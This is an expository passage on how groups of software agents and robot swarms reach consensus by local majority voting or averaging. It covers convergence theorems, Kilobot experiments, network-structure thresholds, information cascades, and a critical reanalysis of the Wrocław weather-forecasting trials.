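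Becchetti and colleagues proved that the leading option wins with high probability if its lead is at least on the order of √(kn log n), where k is the number of options and n is the number of agents. Four times as many options require about twice the lead, up to a cap that depends on n. The time to agree grows in proportion to k when the options start nearly equal. The researchers also found starting positions with a lead on the order of √(kn) from which the lead has a substantial chance of shrinking in the first round.

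The number of rounds needed to reach consensus depends more on the leading option's share of support than on the number of options. In *Consensus Time in 3-Majority and 2-Choices*, D'Archivio (2026) proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, it is roughly one divided by the leader's starting share, up to a ceiling of about √n, where n is the number of agents. If one answer starts with 20% support, splitting the other 80% of the agents among hundreds of answers instead of five hardly changes the number of rounds.

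The tie rule matters more with many options, because three votes will often be for three different answers. An agent can then pick one at random or keep its own. D'Archivio gives the same formula for the expected share under both rules, but the rules differ in speed. If almost every agent starts with a different answer, two messages rarely match, so agents that keep their own answers in a tie rarely change them. Agents that pick at random copy one another, and by chance some answers become common enough to win majorities. Cooper and colleagues showed that in such a group, three-vote majority with random picks takes on the order of n^1.5 updates, while keeping one's own answer takes nearly n².

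However, keeping one's own answer preserves more of the starting information. In D'Archivio's theorems, the lead that guarantees victory under this rule equals the lead needed with random picks multiplied by the square root of the leader's share. In a very large group whose leading option has 1% support, that is a tenth of the lead needed with random picks. This makes it the better rule when the group must agree on the most popular answer, though random picks are better when it must agree quickly on any answer.

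An agent can also break a tie by returning to its initial answer. Bahrani, Immorlica and colleagues (2019) analysed this rule in *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics in Preferential Attachment Trees*, for two options on certain tree-shaped networks, with initial beliefs only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. They proved that the group very probably settles with a majority of agents on the correct option.

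A modest increase in the number of votes each agent gathers per update can't speed up agreement dramatically. Becchetti and colleagues proved that with h votes per update, a group split almost evenly among many options can need at least on the order of k/h² rounds, where k is the number of options. d'Amore and colleagues showed that if h is somewhat larger than k log n, where n is the number of agents, the group agrees in about log n rounds, and a lead on the order of the square root of the leading option's number of supporters is enough for it to win. But each agent must then receive hundreds or thousands of votes per round, and their bound on the total number of messages is no lower than the one for three votes.

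If the answers have an order, agents can agree much faster by each taking the median of three answers instead of the most common one. Becchetti and colleagues cite a proof that this brings the group close to the median of the starting answers in about log n rounds, however many options there are.

### Trials with robots

*Collective decision with 100 Kilobots* (Valentini, Ferrante and colleagues, 2016) tested local voting on a swarm of physical robots, each 3.3 centimetres wide, that exchange infrared messages over about 20 centimetres. The swarm had to choose the better of two sites, one with twice the quality of the other. Half the robots started in favour of each site, so the starting votes didn't indicate which was better, and the robots had to find out by visiting the sites.

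Each robot went to the site it favoured, measured its quality and returned to a central area, where it broadcast its opinion while moving around. The broadcast lasted 500 seconds on average for the better site and half as long for the worse one, so robots heard about the better site more often. In the last three seconds of its broadcast, each robot recorded its neighbours' opinions, added its own and adopted the majority view, keeping its own in a tie. Each robot's messages carried a random identification number so that others would not count it twice.

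The researchers ran ten trials with at most five votes per decision and ten with at most 25. In all 20 trials, a large majority favoured the better site after 90 minutes. The swarm reached 90% agreement after 55 to 69 minutes with the higher limit and after 66 to 80 minutes with the lower one. The difference in speed was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). However, robots rarely had 24 neighbours within range, so the average number of votes was 8.6 with the higher limit and 4.4 with the lower one. Extra votes sped up the swarm because each robot could collect all its votes within the same three seconds. Agents that wait for messages one at a time would not get this benefit.

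Gathering more votes did not reduce accuracy in the trials, but it did in the researchers' mathematical models. In their equations for three votes, the tipping point between the two outcomes is where a third of the broadcasting robots favour the better site. The tipping point rises with more votes, because a large sample mostly reproduces the existing majority, making it harder for the longer broadcasts to overturn it. This is consistent with the finding that more votes help the initially leading option, which is the right answer when the agents' evidence is in their starting votes but may be the wrong one when the evidence arrives later.

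In the same models, voting with five votes was 1.89 times as fast as copying and equally accurate when the robots started evenly split between the sites. When the sites were almost equally good, it was up to 20 times as fast. Copying was usually more accurate when most robots started in favour of the worse site.

According to *SubCDM* (2025), copying and majority voting with quality-dependent broadcasts are still the two common strategies for robot swarms. The paper proposes having only some of the robots take part in a decision, because involving all of them takes a lot of resources. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) gives another reason to limit the number of voters. In its models, the performance of majority voting levels off as the swarm grows and declines if the robots get in one another's way.

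*Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* (Zakir, Carletti and colleagues, 2025) tested a third procedure, cross-inhibition, in simulations and in 24 experiments with 50 robots. A robot that receives an opinion different from its own becomes undecided and stops broadcasting, and only undecided robots adopt the opinions they receive. A robot normally has to receive two opinions that oppose its own before it changes sides, as under the three-vote rule, but it doesn't need to store votes.

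Zakir and colleagues compared cross-inhibition with copying when some updates used information that didn't reflect the other robots' real opinions. The causes included stubborn robots, altered messages and robots that switched to whatever they sensed on the ground. When the worse option was 92% as good as the better one, copying produced a stable majority only if such updates made up no more than about 5% of all updates. Cross-inhibition still worked with up to about 17% if these updates made robots switch directly, and up to 40% if they only made robots undecided. It was also faster, and its speed hardly depended on the size of the swarm. However, it sometimes settled on the worse option, though less often in larger swarms. Without such updates, copying was usually more accurate.

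Chance has the most influence early in a run. *Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (2026) reanalyses ten runs in which 100 Kilobots used a different rule with three possible values. The differences between runs were largest after about 305 of roughly 2,500 steps, then fell sharply as each swarm settled on an option. A fault in the first few exchanges can therefore decide an outcome that the same fault might not affect later.

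### Influence before a vote

*Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting*, a 2018 simulation study, found that when agents voted on separate options, social influence helped the group combine its information and improved its collective judgment. By contrast, some researchers have argued that social influence makes averages less accurate, because it narrows the range of answers and leaves fewer errors to cancel out.

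One possible reason is that a vote discards information that the agents could use if they communicated first. In the earlier example of five classifiers with Gaussian errors, voting was wrong about 17% of the time and averaging about 13%. If the classifiers exchange their estimates and all adopt the mean before voting, they will all vote for the category the mean favours, so the vote will be wrong only about 13% of the time.

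Exchanging only votes can't help in this way. When agents are equally accurate and make independent errors, counting all their first votes already makes the best use of those votes, and further rounds of local voting can at most reproduce the result. Agents that will influence one another before a vote should therefore send their estimates or degrees of confidence, not just the options they favour.

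## Set who talks to whom, and when

The calculations for three votes assumed that any agent could message any other and that all agents sent messages equally often. Real agents may write mostly to a few others, and some start earlier or run faster. These differences can permanently split a voting group or lead every agent to adopt one early answer. An averaging group usually still agrees, but possibly on a value far from the mean.

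### Friends in a group of 500

*Influence of group characteristics on agent voting* (Maleszka, 2021) simulates voting agents that prefer to write to friends. The main observations concern 500 agents that make a binary choice, each starting with a random answer. An agent sends a message to one of its friends with a set probability, and otherwise to anyone in the group. A friend's vote counts no more than a stranger's, but an agent is more likely to gather it. A central program records the answers without influencing them.

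Maleszka varied the number of votes gathered, the number of friends and the chance of writing to a friend, and published three example runs:

| Run | Votes gathered | Friends | Chance of writing to a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | no preference | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 40% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 20% |

When agents wrote to friends more often, their opinions moved closer to those of their friends. Some subgroups became more uniform and more distinct from the rest. Agents with a large and varied set of friends changed their answers less often, because their friends' opinions resembled those of the whole group. Maleszka concluded that a builder could set the overall trend with the number of votes and the speed of change with the number of friends.

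Each result comes from a single run. The third run differs from the second in all three settings, so comparing the two can't show which setting made the difference. The agents started with random answers to a question with no right answer, so the simulation is evidence about how groups come to agree, not about whether they are accurate.

### Two opposed halves

A small model shows how strongly agents must favour their friends before a group splits permanently. Take a large group made of two equal halves, where each agent's friends are the other members of its half. Every agent sends messages at the same rate. A share k of them go to random friends, and the rest go to random members of the whole group. Half of that remainder also reaches friends, so the share of incoming messages that come from an agent's own half is

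k + (1 − k)/2 = (1 + k)/2

At k = 0.8, for example, 90% of the messages an agent receives come from its own half.

Now suppose that a share x of the first half holds A and the same share of the second half holds B. A message that reaches the first half is for A with probability

m = x(1 + k)/2 + (1 − x)(1 − k)/2

Each agent gathers three votes, its own included, so it switches only if both messages oppose it. After one integration, the share at A in the first half is

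x′ = x[1 − (1 − m)²] + (1 − x)m²

The algebra is easier with the lead u = 2x − 1, which is A's share minus B's share in the first half. The equation becomes

u′ = [(1 + 2k)u − k²u³]/2

The lead stays the same if u = 0, which means that both halves are evenly split, or if

u² = (2k − 1)/k²

At k = 0.8, this gives u ≈ 0.968 and x ≈ 0.984, so about 98% of the agents in each half hold that half's majority opinion. Counting the agents that switch confirms this. A message in the first half is for A with probability 0.887. Of the 98.4% who hold A, 1.3% receive two opposing messages and switch to B. Of the 1.6% who hold B, 79% receive two messages for A and switch to A. The two flows are each about 1.25% of the half, so they cancel.

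The balance also has to survive small disturbances. Suppose the leads in the two halves are u and w, both measured towards A, and let s = u(1 + k)/2 + w(1 − k)/2 be A's lead among the messages that reach the first half. That half's next lead is

u′ = (u + 2s − us²)/2

If both halves drift slightly towards A from the balance point, differentiating this equation shows that each integration multiplies the drift by

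(1 − k²u²)/2 + 1 − ku² = 1/k − k

The drift fades if the factor 1/k − k is less than 1, which requires k to be above (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. At k = 0.8 the factor is 0.45, and the two camps persist. At k = 0.55 it is 1.27, so a slight advantage for A grows until the whole group holds A.

Shimizu and Shiraga (2019), in *Phase Transitions of Best-of-Two and Best-of-Three on Stochastic Block Models*, proved the same threshold for random networks with two communities whose members all update at the same time. If the density of links between the communities divided by the density inside them exceeds √5 − 2, or about 0.236, a group in which one option has a substantial overall lead agrees quickly. Below that ratio, some starting positions take a time that grows exponentially with the size of the group. In the model above, the corresponding ratio is (1 − k)/(1 + k), which equals 0.236 at k ≈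 0.618. Copying one random neighbour, which looked slow in a well-mixed group, needs only polynomial time on these networks.

The threshold depends on the voting rule. If agents take three votes from others and ignore their own answer, Shimizu and Shiraga's result corresponds to a threshold of k = 0.75. Camps are harder to maintain under this rule because agents don't count their own answers, which usually support their camp. Lambiotte and Ausloos, in *Coexistence of opposite opinions in a network with communities*, studied a rule where an agent and two neighbours all adopt the majority view among the three. Their threshold, a ratio of about 0.15, corresponds to k ≈ 0.73.

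In that model the split ends abruptly. Just before the threshold, each camp is still about 85% uniform, and simulations with 10,000 agents matched the calculation. The three-vote model behaves the same way, with camps still 89% uniform at k = 0.62. A builder who gradually lowers the share of messages to friends may therefore see almost no improvement until the camps suddenly merge. Random errors are a poor substitute for more contact. At a link ratio of 0.05, Lambiotte and Ausloos found that opposed camps could survive until nearly half of all updates were random choices.

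Averaging has no such threshold. Suppose each agent replaces its value with the mean of its own value and two messages, and let D be the gap between the average values of the two halves. The messages that reach the two halves differ by kD on average, so the next gap is

D′ = (D + 2kD)/3 = D(1 + 2k)/3

At k = 0.8, each integration reduces the gap to about 87% of its previous size. If the halves start at 0 and 10, the gap falls below 5 after five integrations and to about 0.1 after 32. The gap shrinks toward zero for any k below 1, but slowly when k is high.

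| Share of messages kept to friends | Voting: each half's support for its own option | Averaging: share of gap left per integration | Averaging: integrations to cut the gap to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | camps merge | 0.60 | 9 |
| 60% | camps merge slowly | 0.73 | 15 |
| 70% | 95% | 0.80 | 21 |
| 80% | 98% | 0.87 | 32 |
| 90% | 99.7% | 0.93 | 67 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | never |

Both calculations assume that the halves are large enough for chance to average out, that messages show current answers, and that no agent outside the halves sends messages. If agents integrate at irregular times, the voting threshold stays the same. In the time an agent takes to integrate once, the gap under averaging then shrinks to about 0.88 instead of 0.87. In a small group, chance will eventually end a standoff between voters.

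Friend groups are often much smaller than half the population, and a small group needs more isolation to keep its own answer. If everyone outside the group holds A and a share x of its members hold B, an incoming message is for B with probability of about kx. Under the three-vote equation, B can then persist in the group only if (2 + k)² is at least 8, so k must be at least 0.83. Even then, a group of 20 could switch to A by chance.

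The highest chance of writing to a friend in Maleszka's published examples is 40%. At that level the model predicts that camps merge, so distinct subgroups in such runs were probably temporary. Random starting answers also make a lasting split less likely than opposed ones do, because a lead that both halves share usually outgrows a difference between them. Near an even split, the shared lead grows by a factor of 1.5 per integration, while the difference grows by a factor of only 1.3 at k = 0.8.

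It also matters whether an agent's contacts share the same contacts. If each agent draws its own list at random from the whole group, the lists overlap across the group, leaving no separate cluster where a camp could form. Shimizu and Shiraga review earlier proofs that voting among n agents on well-connected networks of this kind reaches agreement in about log n rounds if one of two options starts far enough ahead.

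### Who speaks first

In the model of two halves, every agent has an answer from the start. Groups can go wrong in another way if agents hear from others before committing to their own answer. *Reaching Consensus via non-Bayesian Asynchronous Learning in Social Networks* analyses a model in which each agent starts with an unannounced private opinion that is right with probability ½ + δ. At each step, a random agent announces the majority view among the neighbours that have already spoken, using its private opinion only to break a tie.

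If every agent hears all the others, they start an information cascade, in which agents copy earlier answers and ignore their own evidence. The group is then right only as often as its first speaker, so adding agents doesn't make it more accurate.

A star-shaped network does much better. The outer agents hear only the central one, so those that speak before it all report their own opinions. The central agent then announces the majority view among them, and everyone else eventually adopts it. For agents that are right 60% of the time, the chances of a correct final answer are as follows:

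| | 25 agents | 500 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears everyone, silent start | 60% | 60% |
| Star, silent start | 75% | 98% |
| Full count of private opinions | 85% | above 99.99% |

Most of the star's errors occur when the central agent happens to speak early, after hearing only a few others. It usually passes on the opinions of many others instead of its own, unlike in averaging, where the central agent of a star keeps half the influence. But the group still depends on one agent, so a builder who uses a star loses much of the benefit of removing the supervisor.

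The paper's main theorem is that a group in a network without a centre very probably reaches the right answer if no agent has more than a fixed number of neighbours and no part of the network is poorly connected to the rest. Because each agent has few neighbours, many agents speak before they could have heard one another, so a correct majority forms from independent opinions. The majority opinion then spreads to everyone because the network is well connected.

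The theorem is about very large groups. Its bound on the probability of failure shrinks with the square of ln ln n, and ln ln n is only 1.8 for 500 agents and 2.6 for a million. The theorem is a good reason to expect sparse networks to resist cascades, but a builder can't use it to estimate how reliable a group of 50 will be.

A ring satisfies the first condition but fails the second. Two adjacent agents who share an opinion and speak before their outer neighbours will never change it, because each supports the other. Such pairs form for both the right and the wrong answer, so the ring very probably ends with a correct majority but without unanimity. Bahrani and colleagues found the same obstacle on a line of agents. Their proof of a correct majority also covers balanced trees, in which every agent above the bottom level has the same number of agents directly below it. Someone would have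 to count the final answers in these groups to find the majority.

One busy shared channel can undo the benefit of a sparse network around it, even if the average number of links stays low. Suppose 2,000 agents all hear one another, and each is also linked to ten outer agents that hear only that agent. The average agent in this group of 22,000 has fewer than 200 links. Yet the 2,000 tend to copy whichever of them speaks first, and the outer agents then tend to adopt the same answer. *Reaching Consensus via non-Bayesian Asynchronous Learning in Social Networks* derives a bound for this design. If agents are right 60% of the time, they all end up wrong in at least 13% of cases.

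Mohan and Prałat (2023), in *Asynchronous Majority Dynamics on Binomial Random Graphs*, extended the analysis to networks in which each pair of agents is linked with the same probability p. If the average number of neighbours is a vanishing share of the group but large enough to keep the network connected, the group almost surely agrees on the right answer as it grows. If p stays constant, the risk of a wrong consensus never disappears. It is at least

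(½ − δ)p^(1/p)

If agents are right 60% of the time and half of all pairs are linked, this is 0.4 × 0.25, or 10%, for any number of agents.

Simultaneous updating removes the problem, because every agent announces its private opinion before it hears the others. Mohan and Prałat note that with synchronous updates, any sufficiently well-connected network reaches a correct consensus. The danger therefore comes from having many links when agents hear others before announcing their own opinions. A language model that reads the discussion before writing its first answer is fully exposed, while agents in Maleszka's simulation are less exposed because they hold an answer from the beginning and count it as a vote.

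### Who speaks most

Agents that all start with an answer can still have unequal influence if some send more messages. Suppose that agents send one-way messages to random others, and that each recipient moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the value it receives. Let rᵢ be the rate at which agent i sends, and R the total for the group. To find the influence weights, look for weights πᵢ that keep the weighted average of all the estimates constant on average. Agent i pulls the others towards its value at a rate proportional to rᵢ(1 − πᵢ), and they pull it towards theirs at a rate proportional to πᵢ(R − rᵢ). Setting these equal gives

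πᵢ = rᵢ/R

An agent's influence on the expected final value is thus its share of all the messages. If five agents forecast 18, 18, 19, 24 and 26, and the agent at 26 sends four times as often as each of the others, the expected result is (18 + 18 + 19 + 24 + 4 × 26)/8, or about 22.9, instead of the plain average of 21. Nobody chose to trust that agent more, and it may send more often only because it runs on a faster machine.

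An agent gains influence by listening less often, just as it does by sending more often. If agents update by requesting a value from a random other agent, one that updates a quarter as often as the rest has four times their influence, because it keeps its value while the others change theirs. Mohan and Prałat mention a version of DeGroot's averaging model in which each agent updates on its own random clock. If all the clocks run at the same average rate, the irregular timing adds some random variation but doesn't favour any agent.

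In a large group where agents also receive messages at different rates, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of messages it sends divided by the number it receives, provided that the choice of recipient doesn't depend on the sender. An agent that appears on many friend lists receives many messages, so it changes its value often and has less influence than an agent that nobody writes to. A builder who wants the group to follow an expert should therefore have the expert write to more agents, rather than have more agents write to the expert.

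With pairwise gossip or push-sum, a very active agent only makes the group converge faster.

Under averaging, every difference in activity moves the result a little, but under voting, a difference may not change the answer unless it changes which option leads in messages. If every agent gathers three votes and messages go to random recipients, the three-vote map for two options applies to each option's share of messages instead of its share of agents. Suppose 300 agents hold A and 200 hold B, but those that start at B send twice as often. B then accounts for 400 of every 700 messages, or 57%, and the group will very probably agree on B. If the 200 sent only 1.4 times as often, A would keep a small lead in messages and would be more likely to win.

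How long messages remain in circulation also matters. In *Coordination of Decisions in a Spatial Agent Model*, Schweitzer, Zimmermann and Mühlenbein let agents choose between two options using information that spreads through space and fades. Each agent constantly adds information supporting its own choice, and is more likely to switch if the opposite choice has more support at its location.

When information spreads almost instantly, the outcome depends on one number, which rises with the density of agents and the lifetime of the information, and falls with the randomness of agents' decisions. The group stays evenly split if the number is below 2. At 2.66, about 88.5% of the agents settle on one side. Doubling the information's lifetime doubles the number, so it can turn an even split into a clear majority without any new evidence. Schweitzer and colleagues also found that more efficient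 exchange within one camp helps that camp stay in the majority.

### Strong ties among students

People sometimes cite evidence from human teams in favour of close contacts. In *The Strength of the Strongest Ties in Collaborative Problem Solving*, de Montjoye, Stopczynski and colleagues followed 80 students through a course with three projects. They put the students in new teams of four for each project, so that no two students worked together twice, and analysed 45 teams. Before the projects, the students rated how well they knew one another. The researchers also used the university's wifi logs to see who spent time in the same buildings.

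Only the strongest ties were related to grades. The average number of very close friendships per team member, including friendships outside the team, accounted for about 27% of the variation in grades. When tie strength was measured by time spent together, the strongest ties accounted for 21%. The weakest ties accounted for 1% and 3%, neither statistically significant. Students' measured and self-rated skills also predicted grades, but mostly stopped being significant once the analysis included strong ties.

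Because the friendship survey came first, good grades can't have caused those friendships. But well-connected students may have differed in ways that a six-question skills test missed. The study also measured how well people worked on open-ended projects, which is very different from combining finished answers. And a friend list in a program only changes where messages go, without the trust and willingness to help that strong ties between people involve.

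Maleszka cites the study as a parallel to the simulations, where a single relation has more influence when an agent gathers fewer votes. The comparison of influence is reasonable, but it gives no reason to expect that more messages to friends will make software agents more accurate. Close working pairs may be worth testing as a way for agents with different skills to help one another, and the group can still settle its final answer through wider contact.

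### When fewer links help

The evidence for local communication is stronger in groups whose right answer can change. In *When less is more*, Talamali, Saha and colleagues (2021) gave robot swarms the task of agreeing on the best option currently available. A better option could appear after the swarm had settled, and only the few robots near it would notice. They tested several simple copying behaviours in mathematical models, simulations and experiments with 50 Kilobots. With every behaviour, swarms adapted better when robots had fewer communication links, either because their range was shorter or because they were further apart.

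A swarm with many links spreads messages faster, but most of the messages repeat the old opinion. Robots that discover something new soon hear the old opinion from so many others that they abandon the new one. If robots communicate only with those nearby, the ones that discover something new can convince their neighbours before the rest of the swarm outvotes them.

Under the three-vote rule, for example, if 5% of a group has found a better option and everyone hears everyone, an agent with that option has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.95²) of keeping it through one integration. If half the messages it receives come from others that have found the same option, the chance is 75%.

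The arrangement that protects a correct minority also let two opposed camps survive, and it will protect a mistaken minority just as well. The robots could benefit from it because they kept sensing their surroundings, which gave supporters of the better option a continuing source of evidence. Forecasters that compute one answer each and then only exchange messages have no such source, so isolation mostly preserves the answers they happened to start with. The experiments of Talamali and colleagues also used copying rules, and their models suggest that the result extends to other systems that use such rules. It is less certain that the result holds as strongly for agents that gather many votes.

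### Settings a builder can choose

When agents gather three votes on a question with two options and must end up unanimous, about half is a sensible upper limit on the share of messages they keep to friends, which leaves a margin below the threshold of 0.62. A builder who uses another voting rule should start two halves of the group with opposite answers and check whether they come to agree, since a run from random answers may never produce the split. With averaging, the share can be much higher, but agreement is slower. Closing a gap takes about twice as many integrations at 90% as at 80%. If the right answer can change and agents continue to collect evidence, more local contact is worth the slower agreement.

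A larger friend set is more likely to reflect the majority view of the group. Suppose 60% of a large group holds A, the other 40% holds B, and each agent's friends are a random sample. B will be the majority among the friends of 32% of agents if each has five friends, 17% if each has 21, and 2% if each has 101. This is in line with Maleszka's observation that larger sets steady the agents. Who is in the sets matters at least as much, because closed circles of twenty divide the group, whereas drawing twenty friends separately for each agent connects it. The program can also redraw the lists from time to time so that no circle stays closed for long.

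Having agents answer independently first guards against cascades, and it doesn't require a common clock. Each agent can store incoming messages unread until it has recorded and sent its own answer. A slow agent doesn't hold up the others, since they can start combining answers without it, and its answer still counts when it arrives. If 500 agents speak at random, on average about 28 will have given independent answers before any agent speaks a second time, so even the first agent to reconsider has a fair sample to go on. Once all the answers are out, dense connections are no longer dangerous. If the builder can't enforce independent first answers, it is safer to give each agent a few well-spread neighbours and avoid a channel that everyone reads. Agents should also send at similar rates, unless the builder wants some to carry more weight.

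## Combining the two rules, and the weather-forecasting trials

A group of agents can use both rules, either by switching between voting and averaging or by using one to select answers and the other to combine them. It can also use an averaging protocol to count votes exactly. Maleszka tested switching in a prototype that forecast the weather in Wrocław, and those trials are the most direct comparison of the two rules on real data.

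### The Wrocław trials

The prototype had three layers. In the source layer, each agent made its own forecast, for example from historical data or by copying one from the internet. In some variants the agents then exchanged forecasts and revised their own. An agent whose source was unavailable dropped out. In the integration layer, a supervisor collected the forecasts after the exchange period and combined them into one. The interaction layer showed the result to the user and, during the trials, recorded it for analysis.

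Maleszka ran six variants in four periods between April 2015 and October 2016. The table gives the variants' mean absolute error (the average size of the gap between forecast and outcome), presumably in degrees Celsius.

| Variant | Exchange between source agents | Apr–May 2015 | Oct 2015 | Spring 2016 | Oct 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic dominant value | None | 1.857 | | | 1.193 (misprint?) |
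| Centralised consensus | None | 2.018 | 2.132 | 1.991 | 1.956 |
| Decentralised consensus | Consensus theory | | 1.984 | 1.994 | 1.931 |
| Decentralised consensus with friends | Consensus theory, preferred agents | | | 1.989 | 1.933 |
| Decentralised dominant value | Voting | | | | 1.898 |
| Mixed | Voting or consensus theory, at random | | | | 1.892 |

In the decentralised dominant value variant, agents gathered three votes, had 15 friends each and wrote to a friend 40% of the time. The mixed variant added a 50% chance that an agent would use consensus theory instead of voting when it revised its forecast. Maleszka concluded that the mix gave the best results.

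The printed error of 1.193 for basic dominant value in October 2016, which would make that variant the clear winner, is almost certainly wrong. The same row lists the variant's accuracy as 89% of the best source's. The other rows for that month imply that the best source had an error of about 1.70, and dividing that by 0.89 gives 1.91, so the correct figure is probably 1.913, with two digits swapped in the printed version.

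With that correction, all six variants have errors between 1.89 and 1.96 in October 2016. The mix beat decentralised consensus by 2% and decentralised voting by only 0.3%. Maleszka reported no significance test. If two variants' errors typically differed by 0.3 degrees on a given day, and the system made one forecast a day, chance would typically produce a gap of about 0.05 between their average errors for the month. The gap between decentralised voting and decentralised consensus was smaller than that, at 0.033.

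The results also varied between periods. Decentralised consensus's error was 7% lower than centralised consensus's in October 2015, almost the same in spring 2016 and 1% lower in October 2016. This fits the claim in *Knowledge in Asynchronous Social Group Communication* that decentralised groups can do about as well as supervised ones, but it doesn't show that they do better. Basic dominant value beat centralised consensus by 8% in spring 2015, the largest gap in favour of voting, and by about 2% in October 2016.

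None of the variants did as well as following the best source. In October 2016, the implied errors were about 1.70 for the best source, 1.90 for the average source and 2.20 for the worst. Even the mix was only about as accurate as an average source. The sources probably shared many of their errors, as is likely if several agents copied forecasts from websites that rely on the same weather models. Copies also distort a vote, because identical forecasts can win without independent support.

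It is also odd that centralised consensus had an error 3% to 11% larger than the average source's in every period, because the absolute error of a mean can't exceed the average absolute error of the forecasts that went into it. If the rule was meant to be a plain mean, either the missing sources distorted the comparison or the program didn't compute that mean. The rule may have been closer to a median, which can do worse than the average source. Either way, the trials are weak evidence against averaging.

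The trials also don't test a group without a supervisor, because one made the final choice in every variant. In the two new variants, the supervisor chose the dominant value. Maleszka doesn't specify which rule it used after decentralised consensus, so even the small advantage of voting in October 2016 may have come from the supervisor's rule rather than the agents' exchanges.

### Why a mix might help

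Voting is better at discarding an outlier when the other two of an agent's three votes agree, and averaging is better when all three differ. In the earlier example, the agents' forecasts are 18, 18, 19, 24 and 26, and each agent's own forecast counts as one of its three votes. If the agent at 26 receives both 18s, a vote moves it to 18, while the mean moves it only to 20.7 because its own outlying forecast still counts. If the agent at 19 receives 18 and 24, a vote picks one of the three forecasts at random, while the mean gives 20.3, a compromise.

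The Wrocław mix didn't use this, because each agent chose its rule at random. A builder could instead have agents vote when at least two of the three answers match and take the middle answer when all three differ. For ordered answers, this is the same as always taking the median. For example, the median of 18, 18 and 26 is 18, which is also the majority answer.

A mix might also help because the two rules make partly different errors. If two forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, their midpoint has a typical error about 1.3% lower than either forecast. The benefit in Wrocław could plausibly be that size, but the data are too noisy to detect it.

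Random switching also has a drawback. Averaging creates new values, such as 20.3, that match no other agent's answer, so the next vote may end in a tie unless the agents round their answers first.

### Selecting answers before averaging

Other combinations use one rule to decide which answers count. Suppose seven agents forecast 19.6, 19.9, 20.2, 20.5, 20.8, 27 and 35 degrees. Five are close together, but the other two pull the mean up to 23.3.

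One method is to vote for a bin and then average the forecasts within it. With bins two degrees wide that start at even numbers, the fullest bin runs from 20 to 22 and holds three forecasts, with a mean of 20.5. This is more precise than the bin's midpoint of 21, but it excludes two forecasts just below 20. The agents can include them by averaging all forecasts within one degree of 20.5, which gives 20.2, and then repeat this around each new mean until the result stops changing. Here it stays at 20.2, the mean of all five close forecasts.

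This works well when there is one main cluster. If there are two of similar size, the choice between them still depends on the bin edges.

A trimmed mean drops the same number of answers from each end and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end of the seven gives 21.7, because 27 is still included. Dropping two gives 20.5. No trimming gives the ordinary mean, and the most trimming possible gives the median. Intermediate amounts can be more accurate than either. In the earlier example of 25 forecasts with rare gross errors, the median did better than the mean, with a typical error of 0.28 degrees. Dropping five forecasts from each end reduces this to about 0.24.

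An agent can easily trim the answers it has gathered, but repeated local trimming doesn't generally lead the group to the trimmed mean of its starting answers. With three votes, dropping the highest and lowest leaves only the median.

Weighting answers by past accuracy works with both rules. *FACTS-MAS* (2026), a forecasting system built from several agents, requires each agent to issue its own numerical forecast. It measures the agent's skill against a simple reference before giving that forecast any weight. A common reference for weather is the forecast that tomorrow will be the same as today. An agent that can't beat this reference adds little, however specialised its method.

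Weights affect a vote more abruptly than an average. Tripling the weight of the agent at 24 in the original five-agent example raises the mean from 21 to 21.9, but changes the winner of the vote from 18 to 24. The builder therefore needs better evidence of accuracy to weight votes than to weight an average. In Wrocław, weighting each source by one divided by its squared error would have given the best source only about 1.7 times the influence of the worst.

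### How averaging can count votes

Local voting can settle on an option that most agents didn't start with. Averaging avoids this if the agents average their votes instead of their answers. Each agent writes its vote as a vector, a list of numbers with a 1 for its choice and a 0 for every other option. The agents then run pairwise gossip on these vectors. The average vector contains each option's share of the votes, so every agent can identify the winner by its largest entry.

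*The Distributed Multiple Voting Problem* (Bénézit, Thiran and Vetterli, 2011) describes the same idea geometrically. Each option is a corner of a shape, such as a triangle for three options. The agents find the centre of their votes, and the option at the nearest corner wins.

Suppose agents 1 to 5 choose A, agents 6 to 8 choose B, and agents 9 and 10 choose C. The average vector is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The first few meetings might go as follows:

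| Agents that meet | Vector both hold afterwards | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 6 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | A and B tied |
| 6 and 9 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | C |
| 2 and 9 | (0.625, 0.125, 0.25) | A |
| 6 and 7 | (0.125, 0.625, 0.25) | B |

The ten vectors still add up to (5, 3, 2), so no vote has been lost. But the agents can't yet tell which option won. After the second meeting, agents 6 and 9 would have named C, the least popular option. An agent will name A once each of its entries is within 0.1 of the true share, because A leads B by 0.2. If any two agents can meet, 88 meetings give at least a 99% probability that all ten agents are right.

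That takes 176 messages, compared with 90 if the ten agents simply send one another their choices.

If the agents know there are ten of them, they can round each entry to the nearest tenth once it is accurate enough. This gives the exact counts and reveals ties. Without that step, small remaining differences can make agents pick different winners in a tie. Bénézit and colleagues point out that agents also pick different winners when the vote is close and they stop too early.

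Push-sum can count the votes when messages travel only one way, and *Local Thresholding on Distributed Hash Tables* (2013) describes majority voting as a straightforward use of it. An agent that only needs the winner doesn't need push-sum's second number, the weight, because dividing every entry by the same weight doesn't change which is largest. Lost messages still remove votes, but this matters little if the leading option is far ahead.

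Each agent's starting vector determines whether the group counts votes or averages probabilities. An agent that is 60% sure of A, 30% of B and 10% of C can send (1, 0, 0) to cast a vote or (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to share its confidence. Averaging probabilities does better when the agents' errors are well behaved.

*Toward Organic Computing Approach for Cybernetic Responsive Environment* (Duhart and Bertelle, 2015) uses graded preferences in this way for networks of household devices. In its example, ten agents take 50 iterations to choose one of ten options by averaging how much each agent values each option. If the averages aren't accurate enough for a consistent choice, the agents keep averaging.

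The same gossip run can also give every agent the mean within the winning bin. Each agent sends a second list, with its forecast in the entry for its bin and 0 elsewhere. In the example with seven forecasts, the entry for the bin from 20 to 22 approaches 3/7 in the first list and 61.5/7 in the second. Dividing the second by the first gives 20.5, the mean of the three forecasts in that bin.

### Exact votes with very little memory

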